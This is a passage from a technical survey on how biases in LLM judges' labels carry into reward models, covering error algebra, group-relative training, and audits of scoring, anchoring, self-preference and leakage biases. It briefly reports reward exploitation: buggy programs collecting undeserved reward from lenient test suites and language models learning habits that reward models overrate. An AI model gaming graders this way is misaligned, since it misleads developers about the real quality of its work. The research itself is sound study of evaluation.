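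Human comparisons can undo the compression within a prompt, but not the shift. Suppose a prompt has two answers, which people would accept 80% and 20% of the time, and enough comparisons to fix the gap between their rewards at the correct 2.77. Training can then only move both rewards up or down together. The loss is smallest when the two predicted chances of being good add up to the judge's total, 0.82 + 0.43 = 1.25. This happens at rewards of about 2.17 and −0.61, or 90% and 35%. Adding the comparisons therefore moves the weaker answer closer to its true value, from 43% to 35%, but moves the better answer further away, from 82% to 90%. The average prediction for the prompt stays at the judge's 62.5%, however many comparisons are used.

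The calculation assumes that people's verdicts and their choices between answers depend on the same underlying reward, and that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for everything it labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that using one set of error rates for several language models needs justification, because a judge may err more on one model's answers than on another's.

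With three-way verdicts and a separate spread for each answer, as in the design of Fang, Han and colleagues, the judge's errors can also change the unit of the reward scale. The answer in the earlier example, with an average reward of 1 and a spread of 2, clears the lower threshold 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time. If the lenient judge has the same error rates at both thresholds, its labels change these figures to 85% and 62.5%. The formulas for the two thresholds then give an average reward of 1.9 and a spread of 2.8. Comparisons would counteract any stretching of the gaps between rewards in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but in this model they determine only the ratio of gaps to spreads, so if the judge's labels stretch everything on a prompt by the same factor, that error also enters the reward in full.

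### A parallel result for inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a decision-maker's goals from its choices, such as a doctor's priorities from the treatments she chooses. Like human comparisons, these choices show which actions the decision-maker values more in each situation, or state, but not how good that state's actions are overall.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that one extra piece of information per state closes the gap. The model assumes that the probability of an action rises with its long-run value according to a logistic formula with a fixed amount of noise. Let ν be some known way of choosing actions, and suppose that the average reward from choosing in that way is g(s) in state s. Then exactly one reward fits both the behaviour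 and g. When only the immediate reward matters, it is

r(a, s) = g(s) + log π(a|s) − Σ ν(a′|s) log π(a′|s),

where π(a|s) is the observed probability of action a in state s and the sum runs over all actions a′. Read "prompt" for state and "answer" for action, and this is the anchored reward model again. The logarithms show how much better an answer is than the average one, and g sets the level. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that g can come from outside data in which somebody has recorded rewards, which is the part that a judge's labels play.

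The theorem takes g as known. If the outside source overstates the average by b(s), we substitute g(s) + b(s) for g(s), and every reward in that state rises by b(s). Adding more behavioural data does not reduce this error.

When later rewards matter too, an error in one state can distort the rewards in another. Suppose that action A leads to a state where g is 1 too high, action B leads to a state where g is correct, and a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. The decision-maker's behaviour hasn't changed, so A's own reward has to be 0.9 too low relative to B's to explain why it doesn't choose A more often. The two errors cancel as long as we evaluate plans in the same environment with the same discount. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that differences in value between plans don't depend on g under those conditions. The inferred reward can mislead in a different setting. For example,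 if a reward one step later counts for only 50% as much, A's total is 0.4 too low.

### Which uses of the reward suffer

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for cases like these. Any kind of data leaves a set of rewards that fit it equally well. If every reward in the set leads to the same result in a particular use, the ambiguity is harmless for that use. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) measures the harm as the worst loss that any reward in the set could cause. Collecting another kind of data shrinks the set, because a reward must then fit both.

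This guarantee depends on all the data being true. In the example, the human comparisons allow any two rewards with a gap of 2, including the correct 3 and 1. If a developer treats the judge's average of 3.5 as a fact, the only rewards left are 4.5 and 2.5, which excludes the correct ones. If the developer assumed only that people's average lies within 2 points of the judge's, the correct rewards would remain possible and the error in the level would be at most 2.

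The table applies the test to common uses. Prompt-level error has two columns because some uses can tolerate it only if it is the same for every prompt.

| Use of the reward | Same error on every prompt | Error that varies between prompts | Within-prompt error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several answers to a prompt | cancels | cancels | harms |
| Group-relative training | cancels | cancels | harms |
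| Keeping the top 30% of answers across prompts | cancels | harms | harms |
| Accepting answers above a pass mark | harms | harms | harms |
| Adding up rewards over conversations of different lengths | harms | harms | harms |

**Choosing and training within a prompt.** Adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to a prompt doesn't change which one ranks first, so a judge can get the level of the scores wildly wrong and still choose perfectly. The danger is a judge that correlates well overall but chooses badly within a prompt. Landesberg's judge had a respectable overall correlation, but when choosing among four answers it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have brought, partly because it used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs.

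Group-relative training (GRPO) has a language model write several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Adding a constant to all of one prompt's rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, therefore has no effect. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out that GRPO never needs a common reward scale across prompts. The same paper reports that a Skywork reward model scored the same response higher under "white" and "male" versions of a prompt. This bonus was larger for responses that the language model had written for those versions. GRPO would remove a uniform bonus, but it doesn't remove these differences between responses.

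Older methods that penalise a language model for straying from its earlier behaviour are sensitive to the scale of the reward, but not to a constant added to it. Their ideal solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The rescaling cancels any constant added to every r, but doubling every r has the same effect as halving β.

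*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in group-relative training with yes/no verdicts, the average advantage of correct answers over wrong ones is J divided by the standard deviation of the verdicts. In the paper's model, a judge with J above zero slows learning without changing the final result, and a judge with J below zero makes the language model worse. The lenient judge, with J = 0.65, would therefore only slow learning. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial grading errors, learning changed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

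Their model gives every wrong answer the same chance of passing, but real graders pass some wrong answers more often than others. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied software test suites that were too lenient and found that, as predicted, training did not increase the share of wrongly accepted programs. However, that share mostly stayed flat instead of disappearing. In one run, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated on certain tasks.

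When a reward model filters data across prompts, the prompts' reward levels decide which prompts contribute. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much these levels matter with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers from 0 to 4. They trained three versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model. One learned each prompt's correct average rating, one learned averages shuffled among the prompts, and one learned only the differences between answers to the same prompt. Each version then selected 30% of the answers to 1,123 new prompts.

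The answers chosen by the first version had an average rating of 3.35, compared with 3.23 for each of the other two and 2.85 for a random selection. The version trained only on differences was best at picking the better of two answers to the same prompt (76.1%, against 75.3% for the version with correct averages), so a developer who looked only at that test would have chosen the wrong model for filtering.

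Shuffling the averages imitates a judge that ranks answers well but gets their levels wrong, though it probably understates the harm such a judge could do. The shuffled averages follow no pattern that a network could carry over to new prompts, which may be why they did no more damage than leaving the averages out. If a judge scored the answers to every tax question too high, the network would learn that error and repeat it on new tax questions.

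Subtracting each prompt's average reward would remove the prompt-level error, but it would also remove real differences between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this on six published reward models, estimating each average from separately written answers. The average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33, including for the three models that had learned only from comparisons. Comparisons don't determine those models' levels, but the levels evidently contained useful information. Perhaps a network that has learned what makes one answer better than another can apply some of that across prompts. An anchor label therefore replaces a level that is already somewhat informative, and a poor enough judge could make it worse. It is unclear how much this matters for a finished language model. A preliminary test detected no difference between models trained on answers filtered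 with and without the subtraction, but it didn't establish that they were equally good.

A pass mark is the most vulnerable of these uses to error, because even an error of the same size on every prompt changes which answers pass. For five of the six published models, a threshold that accepted 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer accepted 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. Better answers in the second dataset may explain part of the increase, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell how much.

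**Summed rewards.** When a developer adds a helpfulness reward to a safety reward, an error that shifts the safety scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change their order. If the judge overstates the safety of every answer by 2, every sum rises by 2. An error in the unit, like the doubled safety scores in the earlier example, can change the order. A shift also matters when a developer compares an average with a fixed limit, as Safe RLHF does with its cost, although errors in opposite directions on different prompts can offset each other.

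Reward totals over a conversation are more sensitive to the judge's errors. Each turn has a new prompt, which includes the earlier messages. If the judge overstates every reply by 1, a three-turn conversation gains 3 points and a ten-turn conversation gains 10. Training on the total would favour long conversations, even if the judge ranked the possible replies correctly at every turn.

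## What audits and training experiments show about inherited errors

The harm from a judge's errors depends on their size and on whether they are the same for all the answers to a prompt. Researchers have audited judges that give absolute scores and looked for similar errors in models trained on machine labels. The usual audit keeps the answers fixed and changes something else in the judge's prompt. This shows how easily the scores move, but without human scores it can't show which of two scores is wrong.

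### Changing the scoring instructions

A judge's prompt normally includes a rubric, which describes what each score means. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five judges score 5,421 answers from 1 to 5, then changed the prompt and had them score the same answers again. The new prompts listed the rubric's scores from 5 down to 1 or in random order, replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer marked as deserving full marks.

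GPT-4o changed between 16% and 28% of its scores when the order or the labels changed, depending on the dataset, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B changed between 28% and 46%. The reference answer had a larger effect on GPT-4o, changing about 46% of its scores. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since a judge can score the same prompt differently when run twice.

A score can change without getting worse. People had scored the answers in the two largest datasets. On the larger one, GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.57 under the ordinary prompt and 0.56 to 0.59 after changes to the order or the labels. The full-mark reference answer changed the most GPT-4o scores, but it also gave some of the highest correlations.

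Correlation can't detect a shift in the average score, but that shift can't be larger than the average size of the individual changes. Changing the order or the labels therefore moved GPT-4o's average by at most 0.34 points on any dataset, and adding the reference answer moved it by at most 0.56 on one dataset and 0.72 on another. The real shifts may be much smaller, since increases and decreases cancel. Li and colleagues found that order and labels had little effect on the distribution of scores for most judges.

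When the reference answer had a score below full marks, from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give the new answer a similar score. If a developer uses one reference answer per prompt, this pull affects all of that prompt's answers. Suppose it moves each score a quarter of the way toward a reference score of 2. Answers that would have received 5 and 3 now receive 4.25 and 2.75, so their average falls from 4 to 3.5 and the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.5. Human comparisons could restore the gap but could not correct the lower average.

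Judges also overuse certain scores. Under the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5. Such leniency is a prompt-level error. If it is the same on every prompt, thresholds set at percentiles of the judge's own scores will compensate for it, but a fixed pass mark of 4 won't.

### Showing the judge an earlier score

Developers sometimes send a rejected answer back for revision and have the judge score it again, with the earlier score still in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether the earlier score affects the new one. "Anchoring" is the psychological term for the influence of a recently seen number on a person's judgment, and is unrelated to anchor labels.

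The study used 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight judges scored every text from 0 to 5 in three conditions: with no history, with a note that the text was a revision, and with that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it held no information about the text. Each judge scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four randomness settings. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the full history with no history.

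| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
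| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though two of the seven drops were tiny. The number of calls makes the average for each text precise, but the intervals still reflect a sample of only 20 texts. Scores for code reviews hardly changed (−0.05 on average), while scores for the other three kinds of text fell by about 0.3.

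The value of the earlier score sometimes mattered less than its presence. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. On a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the history removed this dependence, but the score still dropped by 0.46, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. Because the attempt number always appeared with the earlier score, the experiment can't separate their effects.

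The 20 texts had no human scores, so a lenient judge may have moved closer to human opinion by accident. A smaller test used 441 marketing messages that people had labelled by whether they complied with the rules. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it saw only the message, and 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label. On the remaining messages, a randomly chosen wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. In this test the warning prevented that drop, and accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label.

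The kind of error depends on which answers come with a history. If every answer to a prompt has one, the drop in scores is mostly a prompt-level error. If a developer compares a first draft with an equally good revision, only the revision has a history, so only its score drops, by an average of 0.41 for GPT-4.1. The prompt-level error is then about −0.2, and the within-prompt errors are +0.2 for the draft and −0.2 for the revision. Kapetanovic and colleagues used one text per task, so they could not test whether good and bad answers to the same prompt drop equally. A developer can avoid the problem by leaving the history out of the judge's prompt.

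### Judges that favour their own answers

If GPT-4o gives its own answers higher scores than other models' answers, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to separate the two explanations. Nine language models each answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models then judged all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to a source text. Three people also rated each answer on each quality. The analysis fits the equation

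judge's score = a + b × human score + self-bias + family-bias + error,

where a and b differ between judges, so that a judge can be more lenient than people or less sensitive to quality without appearing to favour anyone. A further term adjusts for the quality being rated. The self-bias term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family-bias term only when another model from the same developer's line did.

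The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 when most average scores were between 0.90 and 1. That is still about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could change which of them ranks first.

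Noise in the human scores can look like self-bias. Suppose a judge scores every answer perfectly, its own answers really are better by 0.04 on average, and only half of the variation in human scores among comparable answers reflects real quality. The noise halves the estimated b, from 1 to 0.5. The equation then attributes 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 of the judge's advantage to quality and the remaining 0.02 to self-bias, although there is none. This error is plausible here because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the stronger models and the raters' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28. All three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, but most ratings were high. Noise is unlikely to explain all of the estimated self-bias, though. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar estimates when they used judges from another family as the reference, and both models' self-bias remained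 significant after they removed the weakest models' answers.

Judges also gave longer answers higher scores, but the association effectively disappeared once the analysis controlled for human scores. The human raters shared the preference, so it isn't an error by the standard used here.

Self-bias causes within-prompt error when a prompt has answers from several models. If a judge adds a bonus γ to its own answers and wrote k of the n answers to a prompt, the prompt-level error is γk/n. Each of its own answers has a within-prompt error of γ(1 − k/n), and each of the others has −γk/n. If the judge wrote all the answers, the whole bonus is prompt-level error, and comparisons within the prompt cannot remove it. How much of this bias human comparisons can correct therefore depends on the mix of answers in the training set.

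### Human ratings against GPT labels

Evidence that a judge makes an error does not show that a reward model learns it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that reward models inherit the biases of GPT labels. They cite a comparison in which a reward model trained on about 20,000 human-rated answers from HelpSteer2 outperformed one trained on 240,000 GPT-labelled answers from UltraFeedback.

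That comparison started from Gemma 2B, a small language model. In the same experiments, the larger Mistral 7B gave the opposite result. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench for models trained on the scores alone and for models that also learned from comparisons.

| Starting model | Source of scores | Scores alone | Scores and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | People (20,000) | 55.8 | 65.4 |
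| Gemma 2B | GPT (240,000) | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B | People (20,000) | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT (240,000) | 76.3 | 80.7 |

The Gemma result is weak evidence of inherited error. The model trained on GPT labels scored barely above 50% on RewardBench, about what guessing would score. If it had learned GPT's judgments, mistakes included, it should have scored much higher. It seems to have learned little from the labels, perhaps because it was too small or because the training didn't suit the data.

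The two datasets differ in their prompts, answers and scoring schemes as well as in who labelled them. HelpSteer2's five ratings, for example, include complexity and verbosity, and the tested score averaged all five. A wordy answer could therefore get higher ratings on those two even when its labels were accurate.

Adding comparisons almost closed the gap between the two sources, which shrank from 10.3 points to 0.8 with Mistral 7B. This fits the algebra, in which comparisons can correct errors in the order of answers. But the design is not a clean test, because the scores and the comparisons trained separate outputs of the same network, and the models with GPT scores also had ten times as many comparisons. As with the earlier designs, accuracy on RewardBench doesn't show whether either set of scores put the rewards at the right level.

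### Leakage between related models

A language model trained on a judge's output can also pick up the judge's preferences. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three larger models (the teachers) then judged the smaller ones (the students) against each other.

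For any two students, the leakage score measures how much better each one does with its own teacher as judge. If a student wins 60% of its contests with its teacher as judge and 40% with the other student's teacher, its average is 50%, and its result with its own teacher is 10 points, or 20%, above that average. The leakage score is the mean of the two students' percentage gains over their averages.

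With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen2.5 14B. A high score means the judges disagree in favor of their own students, but it doesn't show which judge departs from human opinion. A score near zero doesn't show that both judges are unbiased, since they might share a bias toward the same student.

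Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers in which one came from a model trained on GPT models' outputs, such as Vicuna. They measured how often GPT-4 chose that model's answer when people preferred the other one, and how often it made the opposite error. The first error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher.

Leakage was higher when the judge was more closely related to the teacher. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6% when the judge was also the teacher, 8.9% when it came from the same series as the teacher, and 2.8% when it came from an older series by the same developer.

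In the version of the experiment most relevant to reward models, the teachers chose between pairs of existing answers instead of writing the training answers themselves. The student learned from those choices through direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on comparisons. The leakage score fell to 5.2% (7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on the other), so most of the leakage seems to come from imitating a teacher's answers, and a small part from its judgements. However, the experiment trained no reward model, and the teachers compared answers to the same prompt rather than giving absolute scores.

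Style explains some of the effect. In a later test, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising the formatting reduced it by almost the same amount. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier was 82.4% accurate at identifying which of the three students had written an answer. A network trained on a judge's labels could also learn such cues without being told who wrote each answer.

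### Reward models that overrate particular language models

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, found that reward models themselves favour some language models' answers. For many language models, they compared the average reward for the model's answers with its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, which summarises how often people prefer that model. The two measures correlated strongly, but some models got much higher rewards than their ratings justified. The clearest case was a version of Gemma 2 9B that had gone through an extra round of preference training.

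The Elo formula turns two ratings into an expected win rate,

P = 1/(1 + 10^((E_R − E_O)/400)),

where E_O is the rating of the overrated model and E_R that of a reference model, here GPT-4o mini. Suppose that people would prefer the overrated model 40% of the time and the reward model prefers it 78% of the time. The correction, CHARM, looks for a number Δ that brings the second figure down to the first when added to the reward of every answer by the overrated model. If the reward gap were the same on every prompt, Δ would be logit 0.40 − logit 0.78, or about −1.7.

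Zhu and colleagues took 20,000 prompts with an answer from each of the two models, used the adjusted rewards to label which answer was better, and trained the reward model further on those labels. A control version used the same prompts and answers but took its labels from the unadjusted rewards. Comparing these two versions isolates the effect of the labels much better than comparing HelpSteer2 with UltraFeedback does, because the versions differ only in which answer was labeled better.

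The corrected versions of five reward models scored 1.4 to 5.0 percentage points higher than the controls on the chat section of RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs that differ in subtle ways. Over the whole benchmark, the advantage ranged from 0 to 1.5 points. A language model trained on choices made by the corrected Skywork reward model also followed instructions slightly better than one trained on the original's choices (74.5% against 72.3% on one measure).

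The experiment shows that a change in labels tied to the source of an answer passes into the reward model and alters its judgements elsewhere. It doesn't establish where the original favouritism came from. Most of the overrated models had gone through preference training, so they may have learned to produce answers that reward models score highly, without any particular labeller causing the favouritism. Shared training data could also explain it.

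The measured mismatch also varied with the subject. For the Skywork reward model, it was 0.32 on maths and reasoning and 0.89 on factual questions. Fitting a separate Δ for each of six categories raised the RM-Bench average from 71.4% to 72.3%. Part of the variation between subjects could be real, since a model with a modest overall rating may be better at factual questions than at maths.

CHARM corrects an error within a prompt, because Δ changes the score gap between two models' answers to the same prompt. It can't set the zero point, because Elo ratings also come from comparisons.

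### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A correction aimed at one source affects everything typical of that source. Before the CHARM adjustment, answers with emojis won 2.4 times as often as they lost in the training labels, and afterwards the ratio was 0.6. Bold text also went from an advantage to a disadvantage, while the advantage of exclamation marks grew slightly. The adjustment penalised the overrated model's habits whether or not people disliked them.

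RM-Bench shows a larger side effect. In its hard items the better answer is concise and the worse one is detailed, and in its easy items the reverse is true. A reward model that comes to favour detail therefore does better on the easy items and worse on the hard ones.

| Reward model | Hard: control | Hard: corrected | Easy: control | Easy: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 47.6 | 49.3 | 88.5 | 89.4 |
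| FsfairX | 45.8 | 45.4 | 85.4 | 87.5 |
| Mistral | 40.0 | 36.3 | 86.7 | 89.5 |
| GRM | 49.8 | 48.3 | 82.9 | 84.9 |
| BTRM | 35.3 | 34.8 | 91.3 | 92.1 |

Four of the five moved in that direction. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their method makes rewards less sensitive to style, which fits the results for the Skywork model but not the others. The cause is unclear, because longer responses had almost the same small advantage in the labels before and after the adjustment. Some of the differences are under a point and could be due to chance, but Mistral's are less likely to be.

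Removing a bias toward length can likewise leave other weaknesses for a language model to exploit. Zhang and colleagues tested ODIN, an earlier method that trains separate outputs for quality and length so that the developer can discard the length output. When they trained a language model against the quality output, its answers got worse, as scored by a larger reward model used in place of human judgments. When a language model was trained against an ordinary reward model that had learned only from comparisons, its answers became wordier and more complex, while their estimated helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. That reward model used no absolute labels, so removing a judge's errors from the anchor labels wouldn't have prevented the decline.

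### The experiment that would measure the transfer

None of these studies holds the human comparisons fixed while varying only a systematic error in the anchor labels. The simulation by Fang, Han and colleagues comes closest, but its errors were random and its measures could not detect a shift in level.

HelpSteer2 would be a good basis for a direct test, because people have both rated its answers and compared them. The human ratings would serve as the correct anchor labels. The experimenter would then train the same reward model on the same comparisons with four sets of labels:

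- the human ratings, unchanged;
- ratings raised by 1 for both answers to every coding prompt and lowered by 1 for both answers to an equal number of writing prompts;
- ratings raised by 1 for the longer answer to each prompt and lowered by 1 for the shorter;
- ratings raised or lowered by 1 at random.

Every altered label is wrong by exactly one point, and the errors in each altered set average zero or nearly zero. If the three sets cover the same prompts, only the pattern of the errors differs. The labels would have to be allowed to fall outside the usual scale, since cutting them off at the ends would shrink some errors more than others.

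The experimenter would compare the rewards for new answers with human ratings and with the rewards from the unaltered set. With squared losses, an anchor weight of 1 and a comparison weight of 2, the earlier algebra predicts that almost all of the topic error would enter the reward model, about 20% of the length error would remain, and the random errors would shrink as the dataset grew. Doubling the comparison weight should reduce the length error to about 11% of its original size and leave the topic error unchanged. Accuracy at picking the better of two answers should hardly change in the topic condition. A fifth set, with labels from a real judge, would show how much of the judge's error follows patterns that a network can learn.

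## What happens when the judge errs more on some answers than on others

A judge that adds a point to every long answer makes an error that depends on length rather than quality. Epidemiologists call errors like this differential, and medical records contain them too. If doctors look harder for bronchitis in smokers than in non-smokers, they will miss fewer real cases among the smokers and perhaps diagnose more false ones. A study comparing bronchitis rates in the two groups will then overstate the effect of smoking.

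*A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* formally defines errors in recording an outcome as nondifferential if sensitivity and specificity are the same in every exposure group, among people who are alike in their other recorded characteristics. Otherwise the errors are differential. The problem was already under debate in 1962, when Diamond and Lilienfeld added "further comments" in *Misclassification errors in 2 x 2 tables with one margin fixed*.

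For anchor labels, the outcome is whether people would call an answer good, and the exposure is some other feature of the answer, such as its length, formatting, topic, language or source. The judge's misclassification is differential if, among the answers people call good or among those they call bad, its chance of labelling an answer correctly depends on that feature. A judge may pass more long answers than short ones without differential misclassification, since people may also call more of the long answers good.

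The feature an error is tied to also determines how much human comparisons can help. Topic and language usually belong to the prompt, so errors tied to them are mostly prompt-level. Length, formatting and source can differ between two answers to the same prompt, so errors tied to them are partly within-prompt. Errors tied to length also have a prompt-level part, because answers to some kinds of questions tend to be longer than others, such as coding questions compared with trivia questions.

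A judge's error rate can differ between answers with and without a feature even if the judge has no preference for that feature. *From Alarms to Probabilities* describes people who listened to recordings of industrial machinery for signs of faults. The analysis assumed a false-alarm rate of 5% to 10% for recordings with clear sounds. For a group with many borderline cases, it assumed 15% to 30%, because the rate had reached 58% in a blind test of the hardest ones. Similarly, a judge that is indifferent to length will pass a larger share of bad long answers than of bad short ones if the short ones are plainly wrong and the long ones hide one wrong step among many right ones.

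### Why overall agreement cannot reveal it

Suppose two judges label the same 400 answers. Half are short and half are long, and people label half of each group good. The first judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75 for both groups. The second has the same sensitivity, but its specificity is 0.90 for short answers and 0.60 for long ones. Both judges label 180 of the 200 good answers good and 150 of the 200 bad ones bad, so both agree with people 82.5% of the time. Any other statistic based on those counts is also the same for both, including Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance. But the first judge labels 57.5% of each group good, while the second labels 50% of the short answers and 65% of the long ones good.

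High overall agreement doesn't rule out a large error in one group of answers. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) report a result by Ludwig and colleagues that labels with 95% accuracy can still bias an analysis by any amount if the errors are correlated with the variables under study. Suppose a tenth of answers are long and half of those are bad. A judge that labels every short answer correctly and calls every long answer good is 95% accurate, but its labels don't distinguish good long answers from bad ones.

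Detecting whether a judge errs differently between groups requires its sensitivity and specificity for each group, because accuracy alone can mislead. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on every topic has nondifferential misclassification, but it is 86% accurate on a topic where 80% of answers are good and 74% accurate where 20% are. Accuracy can also be equal when the error rates differ. If half of the answers in each group are good, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.65 on long answers, and of 0.65 and 0.95 on short ones, is 80% accurate on both. It calls 65% of the long answers good but only 35% of the short ones.

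Published figures for separate groups are therefore useful warnings, but they don't measure differential misclassification. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested judges on answers to riddles from many communities. Overall, the judges agreed with human graders about as well as two graders agreed with each other, but kappa ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that kappa also depends on the mix of labels, so part of that range could reflect how many answers were right in each language. The judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so checking one judge against another would have left most errors undetected.

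Judges that are accurate on average can also disagree often on ambiguous answers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings, which were 96.5% accurate on average. Two combinations that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of ambiguous items. If ambiguous answers are more common on some topics, the choice of judge will matter more on those topics.

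### A more accurate annotator can do more damage

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patients, half of whom received a new antibiotic and half an older drug. The new drug raised the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0. Three artificial annotators then labelled the patients' records. The first flipped 15% of the labels at random. The second missed 25% of the real side effects among patients on the new drug and 1% among those on the older drug. The third missed 3% among patients on the new drug and 30% among those on the older one.

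The table gives the effect that Yang and Wang estimated from each set of labels. The side-effect rates follow from their equation and the annotators' error rates.

| Labels | Accuracy | Rate, new drug | Rate, older drug | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 50.0% | 30.3% | 1.0 |
| Random errors | 85.0% | 50.0% | 36.2% | 0.62 |
| More misses on the new drug | 93.6% | 37.5% | 30.0% | 0.37 |
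| More misses on the older drug | 93.8% | 48.5% | 21.2% | 1.43 |

The annotator with random errors was the least accurate of the three, but its estimate was closer to the truth than the second annotator's. The second and third annotators were almost equally accurate but erred in opposite directions. If the drug were answer length and the side effect were a verdict of "good", the same labels would make a reward model understate or exaggerate how much people like long answers.

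The gap between two groups goes wrong in a predictable way. Write θ for the true share of good answers in a group, f for the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) and m for the miss rate (1 − sensitivity). Wrongly accepted answers raise the judged share by f(1 − θ), and wrongly rejected ones lower it by mθ. For long answers (L) and short answers (S), the error in the gap is

bias = [f_L(1 − θ_L) − m_Lθ_L] − [f_S(1 − θ_S) − m_Sθ_S].

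If both groups have the same f and m, the bias becomes −(f + m)(θ_L − θ_S), so the judged gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − f − m. If the judge does better than chance, this shrinks the gap but can't reverse it or create one where none exists. If the true shares are equal but the error rates differ, the whole judged gap is an error, equal to (f_L − f_S)(1 − θ) − (m_L − m_S)θ.

In that last expression, the difference in false-positive rates has a weight of 1 − θ, so it matters most when the outcome is rare. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, a study of errors in medical screening, attributes most of the bias in a difference between two proportions to false-positive rates, especially the difference between them. The same bias can affect safety labels. If 1% of answers are harmful and the judge flags 2% of the harmless ones, false alarms outnumber harmful answers by about two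 to one. A second topic on which the judge flags 4% of harmless answers would look more dangerous even if it were equally safe.

Yang and Wang also re-analysed two published studies, replacing the original human labels with labels from eight language models. In a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 children, scores from human graders gave an effect of 0.44 on the children's writing, while the models' scores gave 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' (0.73) gave only a modest effect, and the model with the largest effect had a correlation of 0.65. Ordinary noise may explain part of the shortfall, because it widens the spread of the scores, and the effect is measured in units of that spread.

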